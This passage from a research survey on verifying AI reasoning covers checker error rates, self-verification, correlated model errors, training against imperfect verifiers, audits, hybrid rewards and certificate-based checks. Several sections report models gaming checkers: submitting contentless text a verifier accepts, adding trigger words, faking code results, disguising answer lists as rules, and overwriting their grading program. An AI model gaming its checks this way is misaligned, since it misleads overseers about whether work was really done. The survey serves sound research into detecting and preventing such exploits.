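which shrinks exponentially as m grows. Any candidate that fits enough examples is then probably a good one, and the number needed grows only with log |H|. A similar bound holds for some infinite classes, with a measure of the class's flexibility in place of log |H|. In that bound, the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of reasoning steps.

The argument works only if new solutions come from the same source as the training data. Suppose 0.5% of the solutions in the training data divide by a quantity that might be zero, and the verifier never detects it. Its error rate may be just 0.5%. But if a model starts making this mistake in every solution, the verifier will be wrong every time. Soundness rules this out because it applies to each wrong solution separately, however rare.

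Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger goal, called trustable verification, in which the verifier must, for most problems, reject every faulty solution, wherever it came from. This is possible when each problem has only a few correct solutions and an expert can list them all. Every step that departs from the listed solutions is then an example of an error. If there are 1,000 possible steps and a problem has one correct solution with ten steps, that solution provides 9,990 examples of errors. A verifier that rejects all of these wrong steps will reject every faulty solution to that problem, because each has a first wrong step. The earlier counting argument then applies to problems instead of solutions, and the number of problems needed again grows with log |H|. However, the verifier treats a valid solution missing from the expert's list as faulty.

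The learner can need far more examples when there are too many correct solutions to list and it sees just one, chosen at random, for each problem. The safe strategy is to accept a solution only if every candidate verifier that fits the examples would accept it. This strategy never accepts a faulty solution, because the perfect verifier is always among those candidates. But each of the other candidates might wrongly reject a different small share of the correct solutions, and ruling out each one can take a separate example. The number of examples needed can therefore grow with the number of candidates, |H|, instead of with log |H|, which is only about 14 for a million candidates.

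Such examples can't guarantee that the learned verifier will also accept every correct solution without further assumptions. Two candidate verifiers might differ only on one solution that is too rare to appear in the data. The learner then can't tell whether that solution is correct, so it may accept a faulty solution or reject a correct one.

Even trustable verification gives a weaker guarantee than a program that checks a root by substituting it into an equation. The guarantee covers every proposed solution, but only for most problems, and it assumes that one of the candidate verifiers is perfect. Nobody knows whether any language model judges ordinary mathematical writing perfectly.

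### Models that check their own proofs

Without a reference answer or a human grader, the easiest judge to use is often the model that wrote the response. DeepSeek trained *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a 2025 model, to write and check proofs in ordinary language. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first had mathematicians score proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for fatal flaws, then trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and predict its score.

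The verifier could still earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while reporting errors that weren't there. Shao and colleagues therefore added a meta-verifier, a model trained to assess whether the reported errors were real and justified the score. By the meta-verifier's own ratings, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's predicted scores stayed as accurate as before.

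At first, when asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, the proof-writing model tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. The researchers changed this by rewarding honest assessments. The proof's score counted for 76% of the reward and the quality of the self-assessment for 24%. The model could therefore earn 0.24 for a worthless proof if it described the flaws accurately, but nothing if it called the proof perfect.

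In the final tests, one model wrote, checked and revised proofs until one passed all 64 checks or the model ran out of rounds. Human experts then graded the best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. The proofs that experts judged complete had passed all 64 checks, and when the model failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its attempt. This is good evidence that training can make self-checking useful. But the three competitions had only 24 problems in total, and the 64 checks were not independent because the same model made them all.

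The reward for honesty came from a separate verifier. Dash and colleagues tried a simpler setup in which one model wrote the responses, answered the checklist questions about them and trained on its own verdicts. The model's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps. It could raise its reward by writing better responses or by answering "yes" more often, and the second was easier. *Soft-SVeRL* adds labelled examples and a penalty for indiscriminate approval to prevent this.

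### Does a verifier share the generator's errors?

As with proof checkers, a second verifier adds little if it shares the first one's errors. If two verifiers each accept 10% of wrong answers, and the second accepts 60% of those the first accepts, 6% of wrong answers pass both, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 open models on nine sets of questions and measured how much a verifier would improve accuracy if a model kept answering until the verifier accepted. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and the verifier accepts 95% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Then 78% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 18 percentage points. If the verifier accepts 70% of the wrong answers, the gain drops to 7 points.

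Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checks by a model from another family. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more of each other's wrong answers they accepted. Part of the reason may be that recent reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, so the remaining errors are ones they failed to catch. Lu and colleagues found signs of such checking in 96% of the Qwen3 models' outputs, compared with 1–2% for two older families.

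Checks also helped more with mathematics and logic than with factual recall, where a model that can't produce the right answer usually can't recognise it either. Davis, Hanin and colleagues (2024), in *Networks of Networks*, had found the same pattern with GPT-4 Turbo. Using a judge to choose among three answers raised the model's score by almost 9 points in abstract algebra but didn't improve it in geography.

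A lenient verifier will accept many of its own wrong answers because it accepts many wrong answers from any source. *Verification Mirage* (2026) separates this leniency from a bias towards a model's own errors. Six models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged all the wrong answers from all six. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models', even after adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how easy each model's errors were to miss.

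Switching to another company's model doesn't remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choices. Coming from the same company was associated with only about 7 percentage points more agreement, and sharing an architecture with about 8, so most of the agreement above chance has some other source. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may reflect mistakes in the answer key, since two models that give the same correct answer are both marked wrong when the key is wrong.

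Shared errors also distort comparisons between models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, weaker models scored above their true accuracy, because the judge marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

Even a different kind of verifier may not help much. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two decision models, which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. They were often about as accurate as the language models, which cost at least 16 times as much to run. On the most confident errors of one decision model, Jev, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model saved money, but it improved accuracy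 by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. These "errors" are disagreements with human labels, and the judges may share a reading of the rubric that differs from the raters' without being wrong. Either way, agreement among the judges is poor evidence that people would agree with them.

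## What happens when selection or training pushes against an imperfect checker?

A checker can be equally accurate on two sets of problems, yet most of the outputs it accepts may be right on one set and wrong on the other. Suppose a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the checker has recall r and false acceptance rate f. A fraction p·r of all attempts are right and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p)·f are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted outputs that are correct is therefore

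$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r+(1-p)\,f}$$

With r = 0.86 and f = 0.01, 10,000 attempts give these results on average:

| Success rate p | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share of accepted outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,300 | 50 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 860 | 90 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 86 | 99 | 46% |
| 0.001 | about 9 | about 100 | 8% |

Acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is right by r/f, which is 86 here. If the odds start at 1 to 999 (p = 0.001), acceptance raises them only to about 1 to 12. For 99% of accepted outputs to be correct at the same p, f would have to be below about 1 in 115,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing the checker on about 345,000 wrong outputs and finding that it accepted none of them. A measured error rate is therefore rarely good enough on hard problems.

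If f is zero, the share is 100% for any p above zero, and false rejections only increase the number of attempts needed. At p = 0.001, a recall of 0.86 raises the average number of attempts per accepted answer from 1,000 to 1,163. But if the model never writes the right answer to a problem in a form the checker can read, r is zero for that problem and more attempts won't help.

### Repeated sampling

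A common way to tackle a hard problem is to run a model many times and submit an attempt that the checker accepts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives how often this works. Let s = p·r + (1 − p)·f be the probability that the checker accepts a given attempt. If the system picks at random among the accepted attempts, it submits a correct answer after N attempts with probability

$$\frac{p\,r}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

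The factor in brackets approaches 1 as N grows, so the result can never exceed p·r/s, the share in the table above. At p = 0.001, a batch of 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of containing at least one right answer. But it also contains about ten wrong answers that the checker accepts, so the system submits a right one only 8% of the time, and increasing the batch to a million attempts would not raise that rate.

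In a mixed set of problems, extra attempts go to those where acceptance is the weakest evidence of correctness. Easy problems pass within a few attempts, so the problems still unsolved after hundreds are mostly those where each attempt has a tiny chance p of being right. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked accepted solutions and found that the share of wrong ones rose with the number of samples a problem had needed, while language-model judges underestimated that share. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) penalizes wrong programs that pass their tests and finds that further attempts soon bring diminishing and then negative returns. When 8% of accepted answers are right, submitting one makes sense only if the benefit of a right answer is nearly 12 times the harm of a wrong one.

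The false acceptance rate also depends on which model produced the outputs. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks, using a much larger test suite to find wrong programs that had passed the original tests. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, probably because a strong model's wrong programs handle the ordinary cases and fail only on unusual ones. A value of f measured with one model therefore doesn't apply to another. Stronger models' accepted programs may still be right more often, because these models produce fewer wrong programs.

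Checking each answer several times helps only if it raises r/f. If a judge accepts a particular wrong answer 70% of the time, a majority of nine independent calls accepts it 90% of the time. Iyengar tested repeated checking with eight language-model judges, picking one at random for each call. On MATH-500, going from one call to a majority of nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. As a result, r/f fell slightly, and the accuracy of the submitted answers barely changed. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, most judges rejected more of the wrong answers, and using nine calls raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points when the system had 64 attempts to choose from.

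### Why training is worse than sampling

Repeated sampling doesn't change the model, so f stays the same however many attempts the model makes. But each time the checker accepts a wrong output during training, the model becomes more likely to produce similar outputs, so f can rise from 1% to nearly 100% even if the checker stays the same.

The push in this direction is strongest on hard problems. With the usual scoring rule, a response scores +3.87 if it is the only one accepted in a group of 16, compared with +1.73 if it is one of four accepted. On a problem with p = 0.001 and the error rates above, a response that is the only one accepted is wrong about 92% of the time.

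Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied how well a checker's accuracy before training predicts what happens during training. Their paper, *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, is an earlier version of *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They collected 8,000 responses to problems from four mathematics datasets and used GPT-4o to label whether each matched the answer key. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 200. Over 99% of the answers that three widely used rule-based checkers accepted were correct (their precision). However, the checkers accepted an average of only 86% of the correct answers (their recall), and only 78% on the hardest dataset.

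Precision depends on p, the share of responses that are correct, as well as on the checker. If half of the responses were correct, 99% precision with 86% recall would mean that f, the share of wrong responses the checker accepts, was about 0.9%. On problems that the model solves 1% of the time, a checker with the same error rates would have a precision of only 50%.

Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with their hybrid checker, in which a small language model (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B) reconsiders the answers that the rules reject. The trained model averaged 58.3% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.1% when trained with the rules alone and 39.8% before training. Part of the 3.2-point gain over the rules alone came from how rules grade the benchmarks. When GPT-4o graded the same models, the gain shrank to 2.0 points.

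They next fine-tuned the small model as a verifier, which raised its recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73% on answers the rules had rejected. During training, the reward from the improved hybrid at first stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment. After about 450 iterations, the reward jumped while GPT-4o's assessment did not, benchmark accuracy fell, and training collapsed. The model being trained against the verifier had learned to submit text with no mathematical content, which the verifier accepted. Its best checkpoint scored 58.1%, so reporting only the best result would have hidden the problem.

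Nobody could have predicted this from the labelled test set, because it contained only genuine attempts to solve the problems. Huang and colleagues therefore also tested verifiers on 13 kinds of meaningless or misleading answers. On the six kinds they highlight, their fine-tuned verifier accepted between 11% and 35% of answers, and some kinds fooled it more often than before fine-tuning. Two verifiers that gave a verdict without written reasoning accepted at most about 1%. Such a test covers only the tricks its designers thought of. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that researchers fine-tuned to reject inputs known to fool it. This prevented collapse in every run that had previously collapsed, but another search found new inputs that the improved judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

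### Random and systematic errors

Some checker errors do little harm in training. Suppose a checker errs at random, so that its mistakes depend only on whether the output is right. A right output then earns an average reward of r and a wrong one an average of f. Training favours right outputs whenever

$$J = r - f$$

is positive. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which tests this prediction on programming tasks, noise slows learning when J is above zero but doesn't change where it ends up. At J = 0 the model learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse.

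Random errors are therefore much worse for selection than for training. Suppose a checker accepts 60% of right outputs (r = 0.6) and 40% of wrong ones (f = 0.4). Acceptance then multiplies the odds that an output is right by only 1.5, so the checker is nearly useless for choosing a single answer. In training, J = r − f is 0.2, and the errors average out over many thousands of outputs.

Training runs have a limited budget, so slower learning can still mean a worse model. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model reached 20.8% with correct rewards. With random errors and J = 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances. Tolerance for incorrect rewards also varies between models. Qwen2.5-7B reached 75.9% on MATH-500 with correct rewards and 72.0% after researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. But Llama-3.1-8B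 collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30%.

Systematic errors in a checker depend on some property of the output, so a model can learn to trigger or avoid them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in an exact checker for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so they could compare the reward with true accuracy throughout training.

Systematic false rejections only delayed learning. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one model switched to Chinese and then learned to add. False acceptances did more damage. When the checker also accepted answers that were roughly right, f rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps. Almost every response then earned the full reward, so training no longer favored more precise answers, and the model's accuracy stopped improving well below the level it reached with the exact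 checker.

The outcome also depended on what else the model did when it triggered the error. In two runs, the checker accepted any response containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to an otherwise normal calculation. When the word was "python", the model began to write imitation code and make up the result. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the exact checker.

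The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted by keeping only those on one side of the true value. This checker made fewer mistakes on any fixed set of outputs, but training with it produced a worse model, probably because it steadily pushed the model's answers in one direction.

### Systematic errors that did little harm

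These experiments used planted errors that a model could exploit in the same way on every problem. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, instead examined errors that occur naturally in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. Zhang trained two copies of a small model on the same 250 tasks, one rewarded by the original tests and the other by a larger set of about 105 per task. Zhang fixed the analysis plan in advance and repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

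The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but on new tasks the model trained with the larger test set was only 0.2 points better, and the plausible gap was at most 0.75 points. The rate of false acceptances also didn't grow during training. Zhang examined all 2,821 cases in which the original tests had rewarded a program that the larger set rejected. Only about half of these programs were wrong, and the larger set had wrongly rejected the rest.

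The errors were systematic, since the same wrong program passed the same tests every time. But they were ordinary mistakes specific to particular tasks, so a wrong program that passed on one task probably taught the model nothing it could reuse on others. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their 58 studies that the model's ability to find and reproduce an error matters most, more than how often the error occurs. The evidence is narrow, though. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. A larger model or a longer run might find patterns that these didn't.

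### Fixed checkers are exploited too

A fixed program gives no protection if it tests the wrong thing. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles about trains, some heading east and others west. The models had to find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checking program applied the proposed rule to the trains in the puzzle and compared the results with the trains' real directions. It contained no learned model and worked exactly as written, but it also accepted a plain list of the eastbound trains.

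GPT-5 and Olmo 3 models, which were trained with RLVR, sometimes submitted such lists. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models never did. More reasoning made these lists more common. GPT-5-mini submitted them 0 times at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some GPT-5 answers disguised the list as a general rule.

To test whether the checker was responsible, Helff and colleagues trained two identical models with different checkers. With the original program, the share of accepted answers that were only lists began to grow partway through training. The second program was also a fixed check, but its criterion was closer to the real task. It renamed all the trains and cars before applying the proposed rule, so a rule about red cars still worked but a list that named train 3 did not. With this program, the share stayed close to zero.

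A checker also fails if the output can alter it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model could overwrite the program that graded its code. By the end of training it did so in 99.9% of its attempts, and only 1.2% of its solutions were correct.

A checker is exploitable if it accepts some wrong outputs, whether the fault is in a neural network, a missing test or a badly chosen criterion. Fixed checks have a practical advantage because people can read the program, find the fault and often remove it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends looking for such faults before training by automatically generating many wrong outputs and seeing which ones the checker accepts. Zhang similarly sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model, and the results predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests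 would have removed about half of those rewards.

### What audits can correct

During training, a rising reward may come from better answers or from more false acceptances. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that nobody can tell which from the training record alone, even if it contains every output, verdict and parameter value. The same checker could give the same verdicts in two worlds, one where everything it accepts is right and one where some of it is wrong. The model would then receive the same rewards and change in the same way in both worlds, so the records would be identical and any alarm based on them would go off equally often. A person who reads the outputs could still tell the worlds apart, but only by knowing what a correct answer is.

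They also work out when the problem feeds on itself. Let q be the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which changing the model's parameters most increases the log-probability of correct outputs, wrongly accepted outputs and rejected outputs. In an idealised version of training with a checker that accepts every correct output, q grows exactly when

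$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2>0$$

The first term is positive when the features that distinguish correct outputs from rejected ones are even stronger in wrongly accepted outputs. For example, if confident, well-organised answers tend to be right, training may favour answers that are even more confident but wrong. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so wrong outputs tend to spread further when they already make up much of what the checker accepts. A negative first term can outweigh the second, so training against an imperfect checker doesn't always go wrong.

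The remedy is to audit some of the accepted outputs by checking in another way whether they are right. At each training step, Moya and colleagues add a correction that makes the wrong outputs found by audits less likely. They choose its direction so that it doesn't slow the growth in overall acceptance, which means any probability it takes from wrong accepted outputs goes to correct ones.

In one experiment, a small language model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, and the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were right. With an audit of every accepted answer, 97.2% were right, and with an audit of one in four, 95.2% were.

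Success was easier in this setup than it would usually be because the audits never erred and the model could produce all the wrong answers in the same way, by copying the hint, so a few audits were enough to reveal the pattern. The theoretical guarantee requires the audits to cover every kind of wrong output the model produces. Egashira and colleagues instead replaced the faulty checker with the exact one on some training steps. Doing this on one step in ten prevented most plateaus, but preventing collapse took one step in two. In most cases the model kept the feature that triggered the error but learned to give correct answers as well.

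### Combining fixed and learned checks

Combining a fixed check with a learned one is attractive because their weaknesses differ. Whether the combination is sound depends on which verdict is final, and not on which check runs first. Suppose a fixed check has r = 0.86 and f = 0, a learned verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent:

| Rule for accepting an answer | Recall | False acceptance rate | Correct among accepted, p = 0.5 | Correct among accepted, p = 0.001 |
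|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed check accepts | 86% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Both accept | 82% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Either accepts | 99% | 5% | 95% | 2% |
| Learned verifier accepts | 95% | 5% | 95% | 2% |

If a fixed check and a learned verifier must both accept an answer, the combination is at least as sound as the fixed check alone. The learned verifier can therefore screen out poor attempts before a computationally intensive proof check, or choose the clearest of several proofs that have passed, without adding false acceptances. If the learned verifier can overturn the fixed check's rejections, as in the hybrid that Huang and colleagues tested, the combination accepts every wrong answer that the learned verifier accepts. The gain in recall may justify these errors on easy problems, but on hard ones nearly everything the learned verifier accepts is wrong.

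A learned step scorer can also provide a training signal when the fixed check rejects every response to a problem, because it can rank the failed attempts by the quality of their reasoning. Before training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found in *VeriGate* that every response failed the check for 46% of the problems in one mathematics dataset and 83% in another.

When the step scorer replaced the answer check in training, step scores on a set of hard problems rose quickly while the share of correct final answers stayed nearly flat. This result is weak evidence by itself, since other methods also made little progress on those problems. But on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the model trained on step scores got 31.2% right, compared with 71.1% for one trained on the answer check. Its reasoning also averaged 0.51 on the scorer used in training and only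 0.03 on a different one, so it had learned to get high scores from one scorer rather than to reason better. The damage isn't inevitable, since the two kinds of training gave almost the same results with a 7-billion-parameter model.

Agrawal and colleagues got better results by using the step scores only when the answer check rejected every response. When some responses passed and others failed, the answer check alone determined the reward. The small model reached 72.1% on GSM8K with this restriction and 67.7% without it.

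Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, use the learned score on every problem but limit its influence. They first compared several checkers on 750 responses to problems whose answers are hard to match:

| Checker | Recall | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best set of fixed rules | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Language model trained to compare answers | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| Reward model, low threshold | 91.7% | 46.4% |
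| Reward model, high threshold | 62.4% | 18.1% |

Even at the high threshold, acceptance by the reward model multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only about 3.4. The proposed method, HERO, therefore sorts responses into two bands. In one setting, a response the rules reject gets a reward between −0.05 and 0.05, and one they accept gets between 0.95 and 1.05. The reward model determines only where a response falls within its band, so a response the rules reject can never outscore one they accept for the same problem.

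A 4-billion-parameter model trained with HERO on problems that the rules could check easily averaged 62.0% on four benchmarks, compared with 58.3% when trained with the rules alone and 56.4% with the reward model alone. On two benchmarks with answers that are hard to match, the model scored 66.3% with HERO, 57.1% with the rules alone and 54.6% with the reward model alone, although GPT-4o graded those answers.

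Most of the gain came from the riskier band. On one benchmark with hard-to-match answers, ranking only the accepted responses raised accuracy from 62.2% to 65.2%, while ranking only the rejected ones raised it to 68.4%. If the rules have rejected every response, the reward model alone determines what the model learns. The narrow band then offers little protection, because the usual training algorithm divides by the spread of rewards within the group, which turns small differences into large ones. *VeriGate* has the same weakness, since it uses the step scorer in exactly these cases. Both methods worked in the published experiments, but neither guarantees a sound training reward.

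Developers can train a model with a mixture of fixed and learned rewards, then let people use only the outputs that pass a sound fixed check. Bad training would then increase the number of attempts needed without letting wrong answers through. If it lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001, a check with r = 0.86 and f = 0 would need an average of 1,163 attempts per accepted answer instead of 12.

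## How can a task be recast so that a fixed check can decide it?

Most tasks don't come with a sound fixed check, but people can sometimes get one by asking the model for both an answer and evidence that a simple program can check.

### Certifying algorithms

Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that nobody shares a table with someone they have quarrelled with. If a program outputs "impossible", the host can't tell whether this is true or the program has a bug.

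A certifying algorithm returns a certificate with every answer. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) introduces the idea with an abstract version of the seating problem, which is to decide whether a graph (a set of points, some joined by lines) is bipartite. A graph is bipartite if its points can be coloured with two colours so that every line joins points of different colours. In the seating problem, the guests are points, the quarrels are lines and the tables are colours.

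Suppose the task is to decide whether guests can sit at two tables so that no two who have quarrelled share a table. If they can, the certificate is the seating plan, and a checker goes through the list of quarrels to confirm that each pair is separated. If they can't, the certificate is a ring of an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. Say Ann has quarrelled with Ben, Ben with Cara, Cara with Dev, Dev with Eve, and Eve with Ann. If Ann sits at table 1, Ben must sit at table 2, Cara at 1, Dev at 2 and Eve at 1, which puts Eve with Ann. The checker only has to look up the five quarrels and confirm that the number of guests in the ring is odd.

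Finding the ring takes little extra work. The algorithm seats one guest, puts everyone who has quarrelled with that guest at the other table, and does the same for each newly seated guest, recording which earlier guest determined each seat. If two guests who have quarrelled end up at the same table, the algorithm traces both back through these records to the guest where their trails meet. The two trails and the quarrel between the two guests form an odd ring.

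The host only needs to understand why an odd ring rules out a seating. Every impossible case does contain such a ring, but the host doesn't need to know that. If it were false, the program would sometimes fail to produce a certificate, but this would not mislead anyone.

With three tables, nobody knows of a kind of certificate for "impossible" that is always short. Recasting a task therefore depends on whether someone has found a suitable kind of certificate.

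McConnell and colleagues trace the idea of certifying algorithms to al-Khwarizmi, who described a partial check for multiplication in the ninth century. It became a principle of software design after Mehlhorn and Näher found a bug in LEDA, their library of algorithms. By 2010 researchers knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms. McConnell and colleagues also prove that any deterministic program with a formal proof of correctness can be made certifying in a weak sense, with at most a constant-factor slowdown. They call the construction artificial, and the formal proof it requires is the hardest part to produce.

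Certificates also make testing easier, because every input to a certifying program serves as a test, whereas an ordinary test needs an input whose correct answer somebody already knows.

### Proof-carrying code

In 1997 Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, applied the same idea to programs from strangers. A digital signature shows who sent a program, but trusted people can make mistakes too. In Necula's scheme:

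1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of memory a program may read.
2. The producer compiles the program and attaches a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient works out from the code itself what statement must be true for it to be safe, and checks that the attached proof establishes that statement.
4. If it does, the recipient can run the program any number of times without further checks.

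The third step ties the proof to the code. If somebody tampers with the program, the statement to be proved usually changes, and the old proof no longer proves it. If the check still passes, the altered program is also safe.

One of Necula's examples is a hand-optimised function that adds up the integers in a list. The policy requires it to read only valid memory and, if it finishes, to return an integer. A function that always returned zero or ran forever would also satisfy this policy. That is enough for a recipient who only wants protection from damage, but ensuring the right total requires a stronger policy.

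### Planning with an external checker

Planning already has sound external checkers, which step through a plan one action at a time. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) compared this kind of check with asking GPT-4, a 2023 model, to criticise its own answers.

They used four kinds of problem. In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it must give joined points different colours. In Blocksworld, it rearranges stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with misleading names. For example, an action called "succumb" requires "pain". The table shows the percentage of 100 problems that GPT-4 solved in each setup.

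| | One attempt | GPT-4 criticises itself | Sound checker reports the first error | Sound checker, 15 fresh attempts | Sound checker, 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

Self-criticism lowered the score on three of the four tasks. In a test on 500 colourings, GPT-4 accepted 5 of the 118 correct ones (4.2%) and 25 of the 382 wrong ones (6.5%), so its approval was, if anything, evidence against a colouring. In the full self-criticism loop, it discarded correct answers and replaced them with worse ones. GPT-4 judged Blocksworld plans much better, and self-criticism helped on that task.

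The checker's feedback mattered less than its soundness. GPT-4 kept most of the gain without feedback, when it answered the same question from scratch until the checker accepted. Blocksworld was an exception, where GPT-4 solved 87% of the problems in 15 rounds with feedback but only 68% in 15 fresh attempts.

Stechly and colleagues use these results to dispute the argument that models should be good at criticising answers because checking an answer is easier than finding one. That argument concerns algorithms. A program can easily check a colouring by looking at every line, but a language model asked for its opinion may not carry out that procedure.

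Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues tested sound checkers on everyday scheduling in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024). For trips through several cities, one program checked the length of each stay, another whether the flights existed, and a third whether the traveller was in the right city for each event. With up to ten rounds of feedback, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 3.4% to 40%. On ten-city trips, however, it solved only 6 of 200 problems, up from none, because the checkers can accept a correct plan only if the model proposes one.

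Gundawar and colleagues say that every plan their system outputs is guaranteed correct, but the guarantee covers only what the programs test. One task was to meet as many friends as possible in a day. The only check on the plan's content was whether each meeting was feasible, so a plan to meet one friend would pass even if there was time for six.

GPT-4's scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) tested newer models on problems including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks and plans of over 1,000 steps. PlanBench, the usual earlier benchmark, stops at 5 blocks and 16 steps. Gemini 3 Pro solved 233 of the new tasks and GPT-5 solved 205, about as many as LAMA, an established planning program. GPT-4.1 had solved 20. Disguised names are also less of an obstacle. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) found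 that QwQ-32B, a fairly small open model, did very well on Mystery Blocksworld, typically after 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of reasoning. Researchers have also returned to self-criticism on these puzzles, as in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025).

Better models need fewer attempts but still get some plans wrong. Few people would want to check a 1,000-step plan by hand, but a program can replay it almost instantly.

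### Specifications that leave something out

A verified program has three parts: a specification of what the results must satisfy, an implementation, which is the code that runs, and a proof that the code meets the specification on every input.

In Lean, the kernel checks the proof. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, automates more of the proving. The programmer adds hints, such as loop invariants, which are facts that stay true on every pass through a loop. The verifier turns the program and hints into logical statements called proof obligations and passes them to an automatic solver.

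Here is a sorting program in Dafny. The `ensures` line is the specification, and it requires each number to be no larger than any number after it:

```
method Sort(a: array<int>)
  modifies a
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j]
{
  var k := 0;
  while k < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= k <= a.Length
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> a[i] == 0
  {
    a[k] := 0;
    k := k + 1;
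  }
}
```

The program replaces every number with zero, so 3, 1, 2 becomes 0, 0, 0. It also meets its specification. The second invariant says that the first k entries are zero. This holds at the start, when k is 0, and each pass through the loop adds one more zero. When the loop ends, every entry is zero, and a list of zeros is in order. The proof is valid, but the specification forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. One more line fixes it:

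```
  ensures multiset(a[..]) == multiset(old(a[..]))
```

A multiset records which numbers occur and how often, ignoring their order. With this line, the zero-filling program fails, and the two conditions together allow only one result for integers. They would still allow several results for customer records sorted by surname, because they don't determine the order of two customers called Smith.

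A good way to find such gaps is to look for the program that does the least while still meeting the specification. Another option is to replace the list of conditions with a slow program that is obviously correct, and use that as the specification for a fast one (de Moura, 2026, *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*). A proof that a fast sorting program always gives the same result as a simple one would rule out the zeros, even if nobody had thought of them. In a talk in March 2026, de Moura showed a three-line function that applies a change to every item in a tree. An AI model then wrote 70 lines containing an optimised version and a proof that the two always agree. People then have to read only the original three lines carefully.

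### Training models to write verified code

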